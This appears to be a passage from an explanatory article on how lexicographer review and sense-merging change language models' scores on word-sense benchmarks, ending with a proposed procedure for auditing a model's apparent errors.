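The three lexicographers all chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Philippov and colleagues then merged WordNet's senses into broader ones, so that the two senses of "evidence", for example, became one. When they recounted the same choices, unanimous agreement rose to 63.1%.

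The lexicographers disagreed more often when they had a longer list of fine senses to choose from. They were unanimous on 52.5% of the words with two candidates, but only 27% of those with eight or more. With broad senses, agreement stayed between 59% and 74% regardless of list length. All of these items were already in dispute, so experts presumably agree much more often on ordinary ones.

The models' scores followed the same pattern. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, GPT-5.5 scored 66.1% with fine senses and 87.0% with broad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 64.8% to 86.6%, and Claude Fable 5 from 68.1% to 87.3%.

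Merging senses can only raise a score, because right answers stay right and some wrong ones become right. To allow for this, Philippov and colleagues also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. That raised the three models' scores by 9 to 10 points on average, about half the gain from merging related senses. The rest of the gain arose because the models confused closely related senses more often than chance would predict.

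Glite, the company where most of the researchers work, owns the broad inventory and built it for a language-learning dictionary. The three models averaged lower on three public inventories, between 78% and 81%, but still well above the 66% average for fine senses.

The 66% is a poor measure of how well the models handle difficult words, because GPT-5.5 helped determine which items were reviewed. Most variants of GPT-5.5 had already rejected the 96 labels that the lexicographers kept, so GPT-5.5 was almost bound to be wrong on those items. It was right on only about 13 of them, compared with 190 of the 211 items whose labels changed. Its score on the reviewed items therefore depends mostly on how often the lexicographers changed the label. Claude Fable 5, which had no part in choosing the items, was right on about 32 of the 96.

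Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% with broad senses, which leaves about 63 errors out of 214.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Philippov and colleagues also measured how closely the lexicographers and the three leading models agreed on the 307 items. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Pairs compared | Fine senses | Broad senses |
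|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

A model agreed with a lexicographer about as well as two lexicographers agreed with each other when the word senses were broad. With fine senses, it agreed slightly less than the lexicographers did, a statistically significant difference.

The models agreed with one another much more than with people. They train on overlapping text and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent readers. In a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", for example, all three models took "negotiation" to mean the talks, while the lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating.

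Shared mistakes also limit the correction. Reviewers saw an item only if GPT-5.5 had disputed its label, so any wrong label that GPT-5.5 accepted is still in the key. This selection favours GPT-5.5 and models that resemble it. The last correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, but it also raised Claude Fable 5's by 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.8. Fable 5 came out after the selection, so it can't have influenced the choice of items, but it may still share GPT-5.5's biases.

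For a rough idea of how many wrong labels remain, Philippov and colleagues counted the unreviewed labels that other models disputed. Five model families outside the selection panel unanimously rejected 16 of the 4,554 labels, and at least four of the five rejected 51. Even a few dozen wrong labels would matter, because GPT-5.5 has only about 110 errors on the unreviewed items. The researchers plan to get a proper estimate by sending a random sample of these items to the lexicographers.

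The review had two other weaknesses. The software highlighted senses that the old key or the models had favoured, without showing which had favoured them. This may have influenced the lexicographers, even though they were warned that the right sense might not be highlighted. One of the three lexicographers also co-wrote the paper, though changing a label required more than one vote.

The test also can't show whether a model would notice that the right sense is missing, because the models had to choose from the list. The lexicographers could report a missing sense, as they did with "mute".

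### Same meaning or different?

The Word-in-Context task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, normally without providing a list of senses. A model can therefore lose a point by drawing a finer distinction than the annotators did, as the "club" example showed.

Zhou and colleagues checked how often this happens. They built one set of 1,185 sentence pairs with WordNet's fine senses and another of 2,798 pairs with broad senses of 20 nouns. Six open models explained their reasoning before answering, and the researchers sampled 140 of their apparent errors on the fine set and 120 on the broad one. Annotators first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's explanation and decided what had gone wrong.

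| Annotators' judgement | Fine senses | Broad senses |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 76 | 39 |
| The model misread the word in one or both sentences | 19 | 54 |
| The model understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 33 | 21 |
| Other or undecided | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 140 | 120 |

On the fine set, the annotators sided with the model in 54% of cases. If that share held for all its errors, average accuracy without a list of senses would rise from about 67% to about 85%. The true figure is probably lower, because nobody checked the pairs the models supposedly got right, and some of those labels may be wrong too. Fluent explanations may also have made the annotators more lenient, and most pairs had only one annotator.

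The models were more often at fault in the broad set, where they had misread the word in 54 of 120 cases (45%). Broad senses are usually easy to tell apart, so a dispute over the boundary between them is a less likely explanation when a model gets one wrong.

When the models drew the line in a different place from the annotators, they usually drew it too finely. The annotators noted 32 such cases on the broad set and none where the distinction was too coarse. On the fine set they noted 31 and 14. (These notes outnumber the cases of a wrong answer after a correct reading, so some must concern other kinds of error.)

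The models also favoured "different" overall. Without a list of senses or any written reasoning, they gave that answer 69.1% of the time on the broad pairs, though only half of those pairs differ in meaning. They recognised 94.0% of the pairs with different meanings but only 55.8% of those with the same meaning.

One likely reason is that any two sentences differ in some way, and without a list, a model can't tell which differences count. Written reasoning can make this worse, because the model describes each use in detail and then finds more differences between the descriptions. With or without a list, written reasoning lowered average accuracy by less than a point on the fine set and raised it by about four points on the broad set.

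Giving the models a list of the word's senses mainly helped them recognise pairs with the same meaning. Their success rate on those pairs rose from 55.8% to 62.8%, and to 73.8% when they also reasoned in writing, but it barely changed on pairs with different meanings. We would expect this if the models used the list to tell which differences to ignore, though the definitions also gave them information about the word.

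Zhou and colleagues then had the models choose a sense for each sentence separately and used a program to compare the two choices. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, improved from 61.5% to 82.3%. The larger Llama 3 model fell from 95.2% to 93.5%, and the larger DeepSeek model stayed at about 96%. Some small models evidently had trouble comparing two senses they could identify one at a time.

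For the other models, the comparison itself seems to have caused little trouble. With written reasoning, the six models chose the right broad sense in a single sentence 92.7% of the time on average. At that rate, a model would get both sentences in a pair right about 86% of the time (0.927 × 0.927), close to the 84.9% they averaged on pairs when they had the same list. Most of the gap between 92.7% and 84.9% therefore comes from having two chances to make a mistake, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a sign that comparing uses is harder than choosing a sense.

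### Auditing a model's errors

Someone who sorts a model's errors straight from the answer key will count some disputed labels as missed cues and others as wrong categories. These two studies suggest a procedure that avoids most of this:

1. **Choose the items.** Take the model's apparent errors and add a random sample of its apparent successes. Without the second group, the audit can only raise the model's score, and it can't find wrong labels that the model shares.
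2. **Have people answer first.** At least three readers should work separately, with the same passage and options as the model but without its answer or the gold label. They need a way to reply that two options fit or that none does.
3. **Apply a rule fixed in advance.** If most readers choose a different answer from the gold label, correct the label and score the model again. If they reach no majority, or most of them can't answer, set the item aside as disputed or underdetermined.
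4. **Check the granularity.** Among the remaining errors, separate those where the model confused two senses that readers often confuse as well. The same applies to names when annotators differ over whether a court is a building or an organisation.
5. **Look for the cause.** Only the errors that are left should go into the count of missed cues and wrong categories, preferably after a test such as pointing out the cue or supplying the category.

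For GPT-5.5, the third step reduces 399 apparent errors to 214. Using broad senses in the fourth step would reduce them to about 63, but that removes too many. The two senses of "negotiation" also belong to one broad sense, so merging them hides an error that all three lexicographers agreed on. It is safer to excuse a fine distinction only where the lexicographers disagreed about it. The number of real misreadings among GPT-5.5's 4,861 answers is therefore probably between 63 and 214, or 1.3% to 4.4%.
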